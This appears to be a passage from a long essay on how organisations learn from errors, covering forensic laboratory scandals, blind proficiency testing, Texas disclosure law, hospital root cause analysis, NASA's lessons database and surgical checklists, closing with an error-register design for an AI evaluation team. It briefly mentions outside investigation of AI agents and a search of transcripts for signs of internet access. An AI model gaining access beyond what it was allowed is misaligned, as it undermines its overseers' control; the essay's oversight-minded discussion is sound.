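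The FBI's internal review of 1991 fits the first description best. The committee seems to have believed its favourable conclusion until one member saw a real inspection. Lack of money doesn't explain the inaccurate testimony, since an examiner needs no extra equipment to stay within the evidence. According to *Inspector General's Report on the FBI Laboratory* (Maddock, 1997), the FBI itself blamed ineffective management for letting problems go unnoticed.

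Drylabbing in Houston was fraud. The laboratory also lacked resources, and the increases in its budget and pay suggest that the city knew this. There is less sign of ritualism, because the laboratory had little of a quality system to follow by rote.

In Washington, the alleged concealment would be fraud if it was deliberate, and more careful paperwork would not have prevented it. But if the leaders were sincere in relying on their accreditation, that reliance was ritualistic, because accreditation does not show whether a disputed result is correct. The laboratory needed to re-examine the casings with someone who had no stake in the outcome.

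Ritualism therefore better explains why these organisations overlooked errors than why the errors arose. This matters when choosing a remedy, because more money can help an overworked laboratory, but a ritualistic one may spend it on more forms, which a dishonest analyst can also fill in.

### Blind tests in ordinary casework

Accreditation requires only open tests, in which staff know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center uses these but also tests its staff without their knowledge. Its quality division makes up cases with known answers and submits them among the real ones. To make them convincing, the division first studied how evidence normally reaches each section. The centre began with toxicology in September 2015 and added firearms and drugs by December. It also made the second opinion in firearms cases blind, so the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded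 (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). It then extended the tests to DNA and fingerprints (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

Two studies report results for individual laboratory sections. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers samples with no alcohol and at five known concentrations, starting at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for driving. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) asked examiners whether the same gun had fired different bullets or cartridge casings.

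| Section | Period | Blind tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sections in the programme | 2015–2018 | 973 samples submitted, 901 completed | Analysts recognised 51 as tests |
| Blood alcohol | September 2015–July 2018 | 317 cases, 89 of them without alcohol | No false positives, and average readings within the laboratory's measurement uncertainty |
| Firearms | December 2015–June 2021 | 51 cases with 570 determinations | No unsatisfactory results, but 40.3% of comparisons with a definite answer came back inconclusive |

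Analysts recognized less than 6% of the completed samples as tests, so most were realistic enough to work. The blood-alcohol results are reassuring because every sample had a correct answer and the analysts had to report a number.

The firearms results are harder to interpret. An examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would also have had no unsatisfactory results. The 570 determinations contained no errors, but they came from only 51 cases. If the determinations were independent, an error rate above about 0.5% would be unlikely, but if errors tend to affect a whole case, the same record is compatible with an error in nearly 6% of cases.

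Blind testing would have helped with some of the earlier failures more than others. A harmless powder submitted as suspected cocaine could expose an analyst who skips tests and reports whatever the police expect, but only if the analyst skips the test on that sample. In Washington, casings of known origin would have made it much harder for leaders to treat the criticism as a difference of opinion. But a blind case normally ends with the laboratory's report, so it would not have revealed that FBI examiners overstated their findings in court.

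Such tests take work. According to the blood-alcohol study, it was hard to win support for the programme and to imitate real evidence. The centre submitted about two dozen samples a month, and each took time an analyst could have spent on a real case. A small laboratory may also find it hard to keep the tests secret. But finding errors later is costly too. Bromwich's investigation cost about $1,500 for each case it examined, and by then the results were often decades old.

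### Compulsory disclosure in Texas

Texas set up a Forensic Science Commission in 2005. Article 38.01 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure directs the commission to investigate professional negligence or misconduct at crime laboratories and to make the laboratories report it. Negligence here roughly means falling short of accepted practice in a way that would substantially affect a result. The commission applies the rule to private as well as public laboratories. METR, by contrast, could investigate OpenAI's agents in 2026 only because OpenAI allowed it to.

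In one early case, an accredited state laboratory in Houston reported that a drug analyst had used evidence from one case to support the result in another. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2013) investigated and published its findings. Unlike an internal record, the published findings reached defence lawyers, who could challenge the analyst's other results, and laboratories elsewhere that might have a similar problem.

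One objection to making people report their errors to an outside body is that they will stop writing them down. A laboratory that discloses an error faces an investigation and bad publicity, which it may avoid by keeping quiet. US law shields hospital case conferences for the same reason.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely the error is to come out anyway. Suppose a laboratory loses 10 units of money and reputation by disclosing an error, and 50 if it is caught covering one up. A self-interested laboratory will then disclose an error if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in five. The Texas Forensic Science Commission raises that chance by also accepting complaints from prisoners, lawyers, former employees and other laboratories (*13th annual report*, 2025). Blind tests would raise it further.

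Texas has also made it less risky to disclose errors. The 2013 report states that its findings are not prima facie evidence, so a court can't presume they are true until someone disproves them. The duty to report covers only serious failures, so staff can still discuss a mislabelled tube without telling the state. But the laboratory judges whether its own error was serious, and a manager who wants to avoid an investigation has an incentive to decide that it wasn't. The Commission gives laboratories written guidelines for this decision.

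The number of disclosures can't show whether the rule discourages staff from disclosing errors, since a fall could mean fewer errors or more concealment. Regular blind tests would give better evidence, because the quality division would know which errors had occurred and could check whether staff recorded them.

The Commission also licenses forensic analysts, so an analyst who admits a mistake is indirectly reporting it to the body that controls their right to work. Codman's cards created a similar conflict. Texas could reduce the conflict for its analysts by promising not to act against the licence of anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, while keeping the power to do so in cases of concealment.

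## Root cause analysis and lessons databases: recorded but not acted on

A duty to disclose errors, like the one in Texas, makes them known but doesn't determine what should change. Hospitals try to work that out through root cause analysis, a structured investigation of how and why a serious event happened and how to prevent another. NASA tried to spread such lessons through a database. Hospitals and NASA both recorded many more lessons than they acted on.

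### A wrong lens, twice

Hospitals took root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case in which a surgical team at a large hospital put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Staff soon noticed, and the team safely repeated the operation.

The hospital first decides whether an event deserves an analysis. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide that many US health organisations endorse, recommends judging this by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, so a near miss can qualify. The analysis should start within 72 hours, and a team of four to six people who took no part in the event should interview those who did.

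The team then works out what happened and why. *NCPS Root Cause Analysis Tools*, a guide for US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals from the VA's National Center for Patient Safety, uses one diagram to put the events in order and another to explain their causes. In the lens case, the investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room because the surgeon and an assistant had each brought one. The staff's double check had also failed.

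Finally, the team writes an action plan. In this case it included a new protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

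### Ranking actions by strength

The VA ranks actions by how likely they are to prevent another event. The table uses the version in the *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The last two columns are illustrations that apply the ranking to the lens and to the evaluation harness that recorded a lost connection as a failed attempt.

| Strength | Examples from the VA's list | Wrong lens | Lost connection |
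|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to the building, devices that force the right step, simpler processes | A cabinet that releases only the lens in the patient's record | Code that blocks publication while any attempt lacks a grade |
| Intermediate | Software improvements, checklists, lighter workloads, redundancy | A checklist item for the lens | A display of the share of attempts without a grade |
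| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, training, new policies | The protocol, training and poster | An email asking evaluators to watch for lost connections |

Stronger actions mostly work even when people are tired or distracted. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy* (2019) gives the example of replacing a hospital's revolving doors with powered ones to prevent falls. A sign telling patients to be careful would depend on every patient reading it.

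Double checks, such as having two people check each answer key, rank as weaker fixes. A second checker who trusts the first may not look closely. METR's resolution to always graph its data was also a weak response to its time horizon error by this ranking.

The ranking is more a rule of thumb than a measured result. It resembles an older safety engineering principle of removing the hazard if possible, otherwise guarding against it, and warning people only as a last resort. Strong actions can also create new risks. If the patient's record is wrong, the cabinet will release the wrong lens, and staff may trust the cabinet more than they would trust a colleague.

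Weak actions still have a use. In its *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions*, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause. It accepts weaker ones as temporary measures and notes that staff often need training anyway.

### What one hospital recommended in eight years

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined all 302 analyses that a 750-bed US teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 included any proposed solutions. The hospital had a category for the rest, "standard of care met, no action needed", although care that meets the standard can still go wrong from a fixable cause.

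The 106 analyses proposed 499 solutions. (The study's abstract gives the number as 731, but the percentages fit only 499.)

| Type of solution | Number | Share | Closest level in the VA's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% | Weaker |
| Change of process | 98 | 19.6% | Depends on the change |
| Reinforcing an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% | Weaker |
| Change of policy | 44 | 8.8% | Weaker |
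| Counselling staff | 34 | 6.8% | Not listed, but among the least effective according to Kellogg and colleagues |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% | Stronger |
| Change to computer systems | 23 | 4.6% | Intermediate or stronger |
| Other | 100 | 20.0% | Mixed |

Training, policies and counselling make up 51% of the solutions, and changes to the physical environment make up less than 5%. In one case, after surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

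Over eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, and new cases kept occurring throughout. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many cases there would have been without the analyses. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases is roughly one in 11,000. If there would otherwise have been 50, the analyses prevented half of them, even though cases still occurred year after year. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial that had tested root cause analysis or the solutions it produces.

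### Why the analyses produce weak plans

Peerally and colleagues trace the weak plans partly to the name "root cause analysis", which suggests that an event has a single root cause. Techniques such as asking "why" five times encourage this idea by leading investigators along one chain of events. In the lens case, investigators following one chain could easily stop at the surgeon's choice and never examine how the lenses got into the room.

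The investigators are also usually local staff, whereas other high-risk industries use specialists. The hospital investigators have a deadline (60 days in the UK and 45 in the US) and must keep working with the people they investigate, so they may stop at a cause that everyone can accept and that the hospital can afford to fix. Some causes, such as a badly designed device, are outside the hospital's control. Evaluation teams have the same difficulty when a fault is in a benchmark that someone else maintains.

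Peerally and colleagues also cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the recommended actions. At those rates, a hospital would carry out two or three of the 4.7 actions in the average plan in Kellogg's study. The finished report can become a "tombstone", a memorial that lets the hospital claim it has done something. A deadline for the report alone can encourage this ritualism. The National Patient Safety Foundation added "action" to the method's name, making it RCA2 ("RCA squared"), and called the exercise a waste of time unless hospitals carry out the actions and measure whether they work.

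### Collecting reports instead of investigating

Root cause analysis covers only a few serious events. For everything else, hospitals built incident reporting systems, where staff record anything that harmed a patient or could have. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, sums up the result as "we collect too much and do too little".

The founders of these systems hoped to copy aviation, where finding one defective wire in an aircraft can lead the whole industry to check for it. Macrae argues that hospitals instead copied the way airlines stored reports. In 1989, British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of old investigations, mostly of historical interest. Airlines became safer because investigators examined the reported problems and managers had to account for what they had improved.

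England's national health service had collected 1.7 million reports, roughly a fifth of them about falls. Reading them all, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than 160 years of full-time work. Macrae doesn't think the number of reports measures safety, because a drop may mean that staff have fixed a problem or that they have got used to it. Many reports of the same kind of event suggest that staff are good at reporting but the organisation isn't learning much from what they report.

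Macrae thinks hospitals should name the specific events they want reported, including near misses, and keep a catch-all category for surprises. Reports could then be short, because their purpose is to start an investigation. He also prefers that reports go to an independent safety team, since a line manager may filter out bad news or use it to punish someone.

A published reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, agreed that hospitals shouldn't simply aim for more reports but defended the analysis of large collections. It came from a research group that had studied more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for finding lessons in them. Peerally and colleagues also want hospitals to analyse incidents together, because a problem caused by a badly designed product may look like one person's slip until it turns up in twenty hospitals.

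Both sides have a point, and AI has since made it much easier to read large numbers of records. Anthropic used it to search 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. An evaluation team can therefore manage a larger error register than Macrae had in mind, but sorting the entries does not by itself change the harness.

### NASA's lessons database

NASA started its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 to stop projects from relearning old lessons, and put it online two years later. Managers had to consult it before major milestones and submit lessons of their own.

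After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed how the agency handled lessons from past missions. GAO's *NASA* (2002) describes a lesson from the earlier, failed Mars Observer mission about the importance of receiving data from a spacecraft during critical moments. NASA still designed the Mars Polar Lander without the ability to transmit such data during its descent. The lander was lost, probably because its engines shut down too early. The lack of data did not cause the loss, but it left investigators with less evidence. NASA disputed the link that GAO drew between the Mars failures and its handling of lessons.

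By then the database held more than 900 lessons, and nobody reviewed old ones to see whether they still applied. NASA counted visits and searches but not how often anyone used a lesson. GAO surveyed all 192 programme and project managers, and 115 replied:

- 27% had not known that the database existed.
- 43% had submitted nothing in the previous two years, and 23% had submitted something.
- 58% said that NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time.

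One official said it took about two weeks to go through the database. Managers also feared for their careers. One wrote that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up".

They were still learning, mostly from project reviews and conversations with colleagues. Nearly 90% considered themselves very knowledgeable about lessons from their own programme, but none said the same about lessons from other NASA centres, which the database was meant to share.

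NASA accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. It improved the search function and drafted a strategy but never finalised it. Until 2007, NASA required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project. It then relaxed the rule to require them only at the end, when many of the people who remembered the early mistakes had moved on.

Ten years after GAO's report, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that little had improved. Of 28 managers whose projects had launched since 2005, 16 had used the database, but only 6 of them found it useful. One manager found nothing of use in it, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve of the 28 had contributed to it.

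Funding and compliance did not guarantee that a NASA centre would contribute many lessons. Only two of the agency's ten centres, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the Glenn Research Center, fully followed the rules for handling lessons. From 2008 to 2010, JPL received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while Glenn received about $470,000 and contributed 5. The comparison is rough because some of Glenn's money paid for work on behalf of the whole agency, and the number of lessons doesn't show whether anyone used them.

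The NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether the system was worth the $782,000 NASA spent on it in 2011. NASA agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer and write a new strategy by March 2013. But its chief engineer defended the spending by citing monthly usage figures, although visits to a database are poor evidence that it changes anyone's work. The Inspector General remained sceptical and kept the recommendation about the spending open.

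### From a record to a change in the work

NASA's managers were required to use the lessons database but had little time or money for it. One said that recording lessons was essentially unfunded work and that teams broke up soon after launch. A lesson therefore needs an owner who will still be there after the project ends.

The owner needs a deadline for the action as well as for the report. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an association of hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting to check the results, design new actions if necessary and pass obstacles up to senior managers. The hospital should also review events that recur and check that staff keep to the changes for 12 to 18 months.

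People are more likely to use a lesson if they come across it without searching. Six of NASA's ten centres did not link lessons to their engineering standards, so an engineer could follow a standard and never see the related lesson. The US Department of Energy emailed important lessons to its staff. Ford required each car plant to raise its productivity by 5% a year, and a database of tested improvements helped managers do so. GAO chose the department and Ford because they were known for sharing knowledge, so although their examples show what is possible, they cannot establish what caused their success.

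Sometimes applying a lesson also requires somebody with the authority to stop the work. An email about Mars Observer might have reminded the Mars Polar Lander's designers to transmit data during the descent, but they were under pressure to save money and could still have decided against it. A reviewer with the power to reject the design could have required it. Accredited laboratories assign this authority in advance.

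There is little direct evidence that stronger follow-up prevents errors. Changes came faster in the surgical department with a follow-up subcommittee, but that doesn't show that the changes worked. Counting later events helps little when they are as rare as the objects left inside patients in Kellogg's study, about three a year. Checking that staff follow a measure is easier, but they may follow one that doesn't work. The hospital could test a device such as the lens cabinet by requesting the wrong lens for a fictional patient and seeing whether the cabinet opens.

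## The surgical safety checklist and how checklists lose their effect

The VA's ranking of fixes puts checklists in the middle, above training and below changes to equipment. A checklist depends on people, as training does, but it reminds them while they can still act. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial of root cause analysis, but researchers have tested the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008, on a large scale. Deaths fell by almost half in the first study, but hardly at all when a whole Canadian province adopted surgical checklists.

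### Three pauses and 19 items

The WHO list has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points. At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body, and any allergies. They also check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

The "time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. Someone confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation calls for them. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse checks that no needle, sponge or instrument is missing, and the team discusses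 the patient's recovery.

Some of these items are mainly reminders, such as the antibiotic check, which one person could do by silently reading a poster. Others work only if the team discusses them aloud. A nurse who hears that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can get blood ready, and a trainee who has already spoken once may find it easier to object later. The list's designers wanted the whole team to know whether it had taken each safety step.

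### Eight hospitals and then a province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the list in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Trained data collectors tracked deaths and complications at each hospital before and after staff started using the list. The study took less than a year.

Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

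| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

In the first study, complications fell at all eight hospitals, though the change was statistically significant at only three. The largest fall, from 21.4% to 5.5%, was at a hospital in a poorer country where wound infections had been very common. The share of patients there who needed antibiotics and got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which plausibly explains the improvement. Without that hospital, the overall complication rate would have fallen from about 10% to 7%.

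The results from one of the richer hospitals are harder to explain. Its staff already carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and that rate did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new conversations may have helped, or something else may have improved at the same time.

In Ontario, the odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals introduced checklists, with a plausible range from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range rules out an effect as large as the first study's, but not a modest benefit. There were six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations. If the checklists caused that drop, they would be well worth a few minutes of talking. But reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 300,000 operations in each period.

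### Why the two studies disagree

The eight hospitals had more help introducing the checklist than the Ontario hospitals did. Each had a local leader, support from its management, information about its own weaknesses and a visit from the lead researchers. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the ministry did not require team training. Urbach and colleagues noted that the other studies with large effects had either combined a checklist with extensive team training or used much longer checklists that covered the whole hospital stay.

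Ontario's hospitals may also have overstated how often they used the surgical safety checklist. After June 2010, they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, considered such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). A group that had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the study's methods in a reply published by Longwoods, and worried that publishing the study would harm patients.

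Poor use could in theory account for the whole difference. If a checklist prevents 47% of deaths when a team uses it properly, but only one team in five does so, deaths will fall by about 9%. They will fall by the same amount if every team uses it properly and it prevents only 9% of deaths. We can't tell from the Ontario data which is the case. But use was far from perfect in the eight hospitals too, where only 57% of patients received all six measured safety steps after the hospitals adopted the checklist.

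The true effect may be smaller than the first study suggested. Staff in the eight hospitals may have been more careful because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement with and without an observer in the operating room, but staff knew about the study either way. Favourable results are also more likely to be published. Of the 101 hospitals in Ontario, complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant changes. A researcher who had studied only one of the six hospitals where complications fell could have reported a success.

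A hospital tends to improve after a bad year whatever it does. This effect, called regression to the mean, probably explains less, because the WHO chose its eight hospitals for their geographical spread. It could still have exaggerated the fall at the hospital with many wound infections if a temporary outbreak had raised the earlier figure.

A checklist may help most where staff often miss basic steps, and staff in Ontario's hospitals may have rarely missed them. This explanation would fit most of the results, but not those of the richer hospital, where complications fell even though staff completed the measured steps about as often as before.

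### Ticked boxes and spoken words

Several studies have compared what surgical teams report with what they do. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a children's hospital often skipped items, and attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the list. Colorado's hospitals reported that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore had trained observers watch 854 cases at ten hospitals, and also found that compliance fell short.

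Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic record of the same operations. The hospital had adapted the WHO checklist, and a nurse ticked the items on a screen. The record showed that teams completed 89% of the items, but the video showed that they completed 47%.

| Item | Teams that said it at the right time | Teams with a tick in the record |
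|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at the time out | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Introductions | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Position of the patient, at the time out | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Count of needles, sponges and instruments, at the sign out | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |

Staff did more of the safety work than the gap suggests, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud in the correct phase. Every team counted its instruments, for example, but most did so too early to be sure that nothing had gone missing by the end. Staff also checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine without saying so. Introductions have to be spoken, so silent completion can't explain why they were missing, and the record of them was almost entirely wrong.

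A hospital that relied on its checklist records would conclude that the checklist was working well. An AI evaluation team can more easily check whether it did the items it ticked, because its logs often record whether and when someone ran a test.

### Full checklists and easier patients

If checklists work, patients should do better when the team completes the whole list. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams did so for only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the hospital had a checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed the list and about the same for those whose teams completed only part of it.

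But teams find it easier to complete a checklist for easy cases. Suppose a checklist has no effect, and a hospital treats 900 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 emergency patients, of whom 10% die. Its teams complete the checklist for 40% of the routine patients but only 10% of the emergency patients. About 1.2% of the patients with a completed checklist will die, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the checklist will seem to cut the death rate by almost half.

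The Dutch figures show a sign of this problem. Patients whose teams didn't complete the checklist had 57% higher odds of death than patients treated before the hospital had one. Failing to complete a checklist should not make an operation more dangerous than having no checklist, so these patients were probably sicker or their cases more urgent. Urbach and colleagues thought such differences between patients probably explained much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists. The same differences would make completed checklists look more effective than they were.

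### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Supporters of checklists often cite the Keystone project, which aimed to prevent infections from central lines (tubes that doctors insert into a large vein) in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan. The checklist covered five practices, such as washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine and removing lines the patient no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central line use within 18 months, according to the abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*.

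*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argued that the checklist was only part of the reason infections fell. According to the paper, the units met regularly, came to see infections as a problem they could solve together and didn't want to fall behind the others. The project used several methods to change the units' culture and used infection data to keep pressure on them. Its leaders relied mainly on persuasion but occasionally threatened units that lagged. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after they knew the results, and one of them, Peter Pronovost, had led the project.

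England tried to repeat the success in more than 200 intensive care units between April 2009 and March 2011. Under the programme, Matching Michigan, the rate fell to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter days, almost the same as Michigan's. But the units joined in four groups, one after another, so researchers could compare units in the programme with those still waiting. Infections were falling just as fast in the waiting units, and also outside intensive care, where the programme wasn't operating. A before-and-after comparison like the one in the WHO study would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the programme.

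*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) is based on about 910 hours of observation in 19 units, 17 of which took part in the Matching Michigan programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work, and staff in five said it had strengthened earlier efforts. It had little influence on the other 11. Staff in only eight of the 17 units realised that they should use the checklist while inserting a line, rather than fill it in later as an audit form, and only two units consistently used it as intended.

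English hospitals had less to gain than Michigan's. The recommended practices had been national policy since 2007, and the first group started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, less than half Michigan's initial rate. Many staff also saw the programme as one more order from the government.

The programme also left out some things that had probably mattered in Michigan. Units from different hospitals met only at two training events and rarely joined the later online meetings. The Michigan programme had asked for infection figures from staff independent of the intensive care units, but English units could decide how to collect theirs. Some units then dismissed high rates as bad data, while others took low but unreliable rates as proof that they had nothing to improve.

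None of this shows that the Michigan programme failed in Michigan. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. But a hospital that copies only the checklist doesn't get the meetings, data and leadership that came with it.

### How a checklist decays

Most of these studies observed a checklist at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish a checklist that has lost its effect from one that staff never used properly. But they show several ways a checklist can become useless while staff keep ticking the boxes.

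**Items stop matching the work.** In Copenhagen, staff discussed the patient's position before the anaesthetic, but the checklist put this item later, at the time out. Nobody mentioned it then, but 43 of the 45 records had it ticked. Staff there also checked the pulse oximeter without a prompt, and only one team mentioned it at the sign in, so that item had probably lost its purpose. The reminder was useful at one of the eight hospitals in the WHO study, where staff had used the device for only 69% of patients. *City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012) cites the complaint that some questions come too late for the team to correct the problem.

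**The list grows.** Copenhagen's version had 28 items, nine more than the original. Its teams said 40% of the items aloud in the 15-item sign in, 47% in the eight-item time out and 57% in the five-item sign out, when they did one. This suggests that shorter lists get more attention, but the phases also differ in other ways. During the sign in, for instance, people were coming and going and preparing equipment. A paediatric surgeon quoted in Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklist Implementation* (2018) said that "checklists only work if they are short". However, *No signs of check-list fatigue*, a study of three Swiss hospitals, found that adding a second briefing during operations improved the quality of the briefing before them. The amount of checking may therefore matter less than whether staff find it useful.

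**People complete checks out of habit.** *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a "knife check" that a team carried out just before the first cut, to avoid operating on the wrong side of the head. The hospital found no wrong-side errors in the first 12 months. Six months later, a trainee positioned a patient for an operation on the right, although the tumour was on the left. The anaesthetist, nurse and surgeon did the check as usual. They agreed that the operation was on the left and that they had prepared the left side, and then they cut on the right. The senior surgeon returned, looked at the scans and stopped the operation before anyone had opened the skull.

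Two paediatric surgeons measured this kind of inattention by deliberately making errors in 120 time outs, such as naming the wrong side or a false allergy. Their colleagues didn't know about the test. The teams went through every item each time but challenged only 54% of the errors, and the surgeons corrected the rest themselves. Trainees and students rarely spoke up. A video of a team saying every item aloud would not, then, prove that anybody was listening.

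**The people who knew the reasons leave.** The evidence for this is only indirect. In the English unit that Matching Michigan transformed, a determined senior doctor had explained the new rules and followed them in front of junior staff. A successor who had never seen the unit's high infection rates might keep the form but not insist that staff use it. Several other units resisted wearing hats and masks because their doctors saw no good evidence for them. If staff don't know the reason for an item, they can't tell whether it is useful, so they may drop a useful check or keep a useless one.

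### Remedies and their results

Some hospitals have asked the people who use the list to redesign it. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes one such effort, which involved Levy and several colleagues from the earlier children's hospital study. Staff adapted the list to their own needs, defined its items more clearly and agreed on a standard way to carry it out. The hospital had originally expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified what they should do. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, according to a summary by ECRI (2014), an organisation that works on patient safety. Because the hospital changed several things at once, nobody can tell which of them raised adherence. The figures also measure use of the list rather than patients' health.

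Including someone with a personal interest in the answers may also help. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observers watched 484 checks before children's operations and looked at items that parents would know about, such as the child's allergies and weight. Teams typically covered five of these items when a parent was there and two when no parent was. The study didn't randomly assign parents to attend, so the cases without them may have differed in other ways, but the gap is wide, and it is easy to believe that a parent would notice if a nurse skipped the question about allergies.

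In the transformed English unit, senior nurses watched doctors insert lines and had explicit permission to interrupt. They watched the senior doctors too, so trainees could see that the same rules applied to everyone. The nurses could enforce the checklist this way, but they depended on the support of the doctors in charge. At another unit, a trainee described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because one senior doctor wouldn't allow any other way.

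Better measurement makes it easier to notice when a checklist is losing its effect. Patient Safety Solutions reports that researchers have developed an observation tool, CheckPOINT, that rates both whether a team covers the checklist items and how well it carries them out. A hospital could use it on a random sample of operations instead of counting ticked boxes. Planting errors is a stricter test because it shows whether the check catches them, but it takes planning and requires safeguards for patients.

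A hospital can also change what people must do to complete an item. The neurosurgical team confirmed the wrong side by agreeing with one another, and the senior surgeon found the error by looking at the scans. An item that requires someone to read the side from the scan and point to it on the patient would be harder to complete from memory. Equipment could replace some items, as with the cabinet that releases only the correct lens. That would shorten the list and leave more time for the items that need a conversation.

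## Designing an error register, review meeting and enforcement rules for an evaluation team

A team of ten evaluators could learn from its errors with one shared register, a one-hour meeting each month and a few rules that its software enforces. Nobody has tested this combination. Some of its parts rest on evidence from hospitals and laboratories, but the deadlines and thresholds are judgement calls, so a team should change any that don't work.

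### Error logs and postmortems

*Minimizing Mistakes in Psychological Science* (Rouder, Haaf and Snyder, 2019) applies the principles of high-reliability organisations in dangerous industries, such as aviation, to ordinary mistakes in small psychology labs. Its advice includes logging errors and running analyses in code. The Association for Psychological Science's *Insights From High-Risk Fields Can Help Minimize Mistakes in the Lab* explains that menu-driven programs such as Excel don't record the user's choices, so colleagues may be unable to recreate a graph. An evaluation team could similarly have a script insert every number into its reports, so that nobody copies a figure from the wrong run.

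*Highly reliable organizations and your lab* (Rouder, 2015) describes a lab member who found that the "z" key on a keyboard in one testing room had to be pressed three times to register. The keyboard was already in the trash, but he told Rouder because he knew the fault affected some experiments. Replacing the keyboard without reporting the fault would have protected later participants but left the earlier data unexamined. *Error tight* (Strand, 2023) offers exercises that a group can do in a lab meeting to find where errors could enter its work before any occur.

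Software companies commonly write a blameless postmortem after an outage, with a timeline, the contributing causes and a list of actions. Each action gets an owner and goes into the same tracking system as ordinary programming work, so the team has to prioritize it against its other work. An evaluation team can easily do the same because it probably already has a tracking system.

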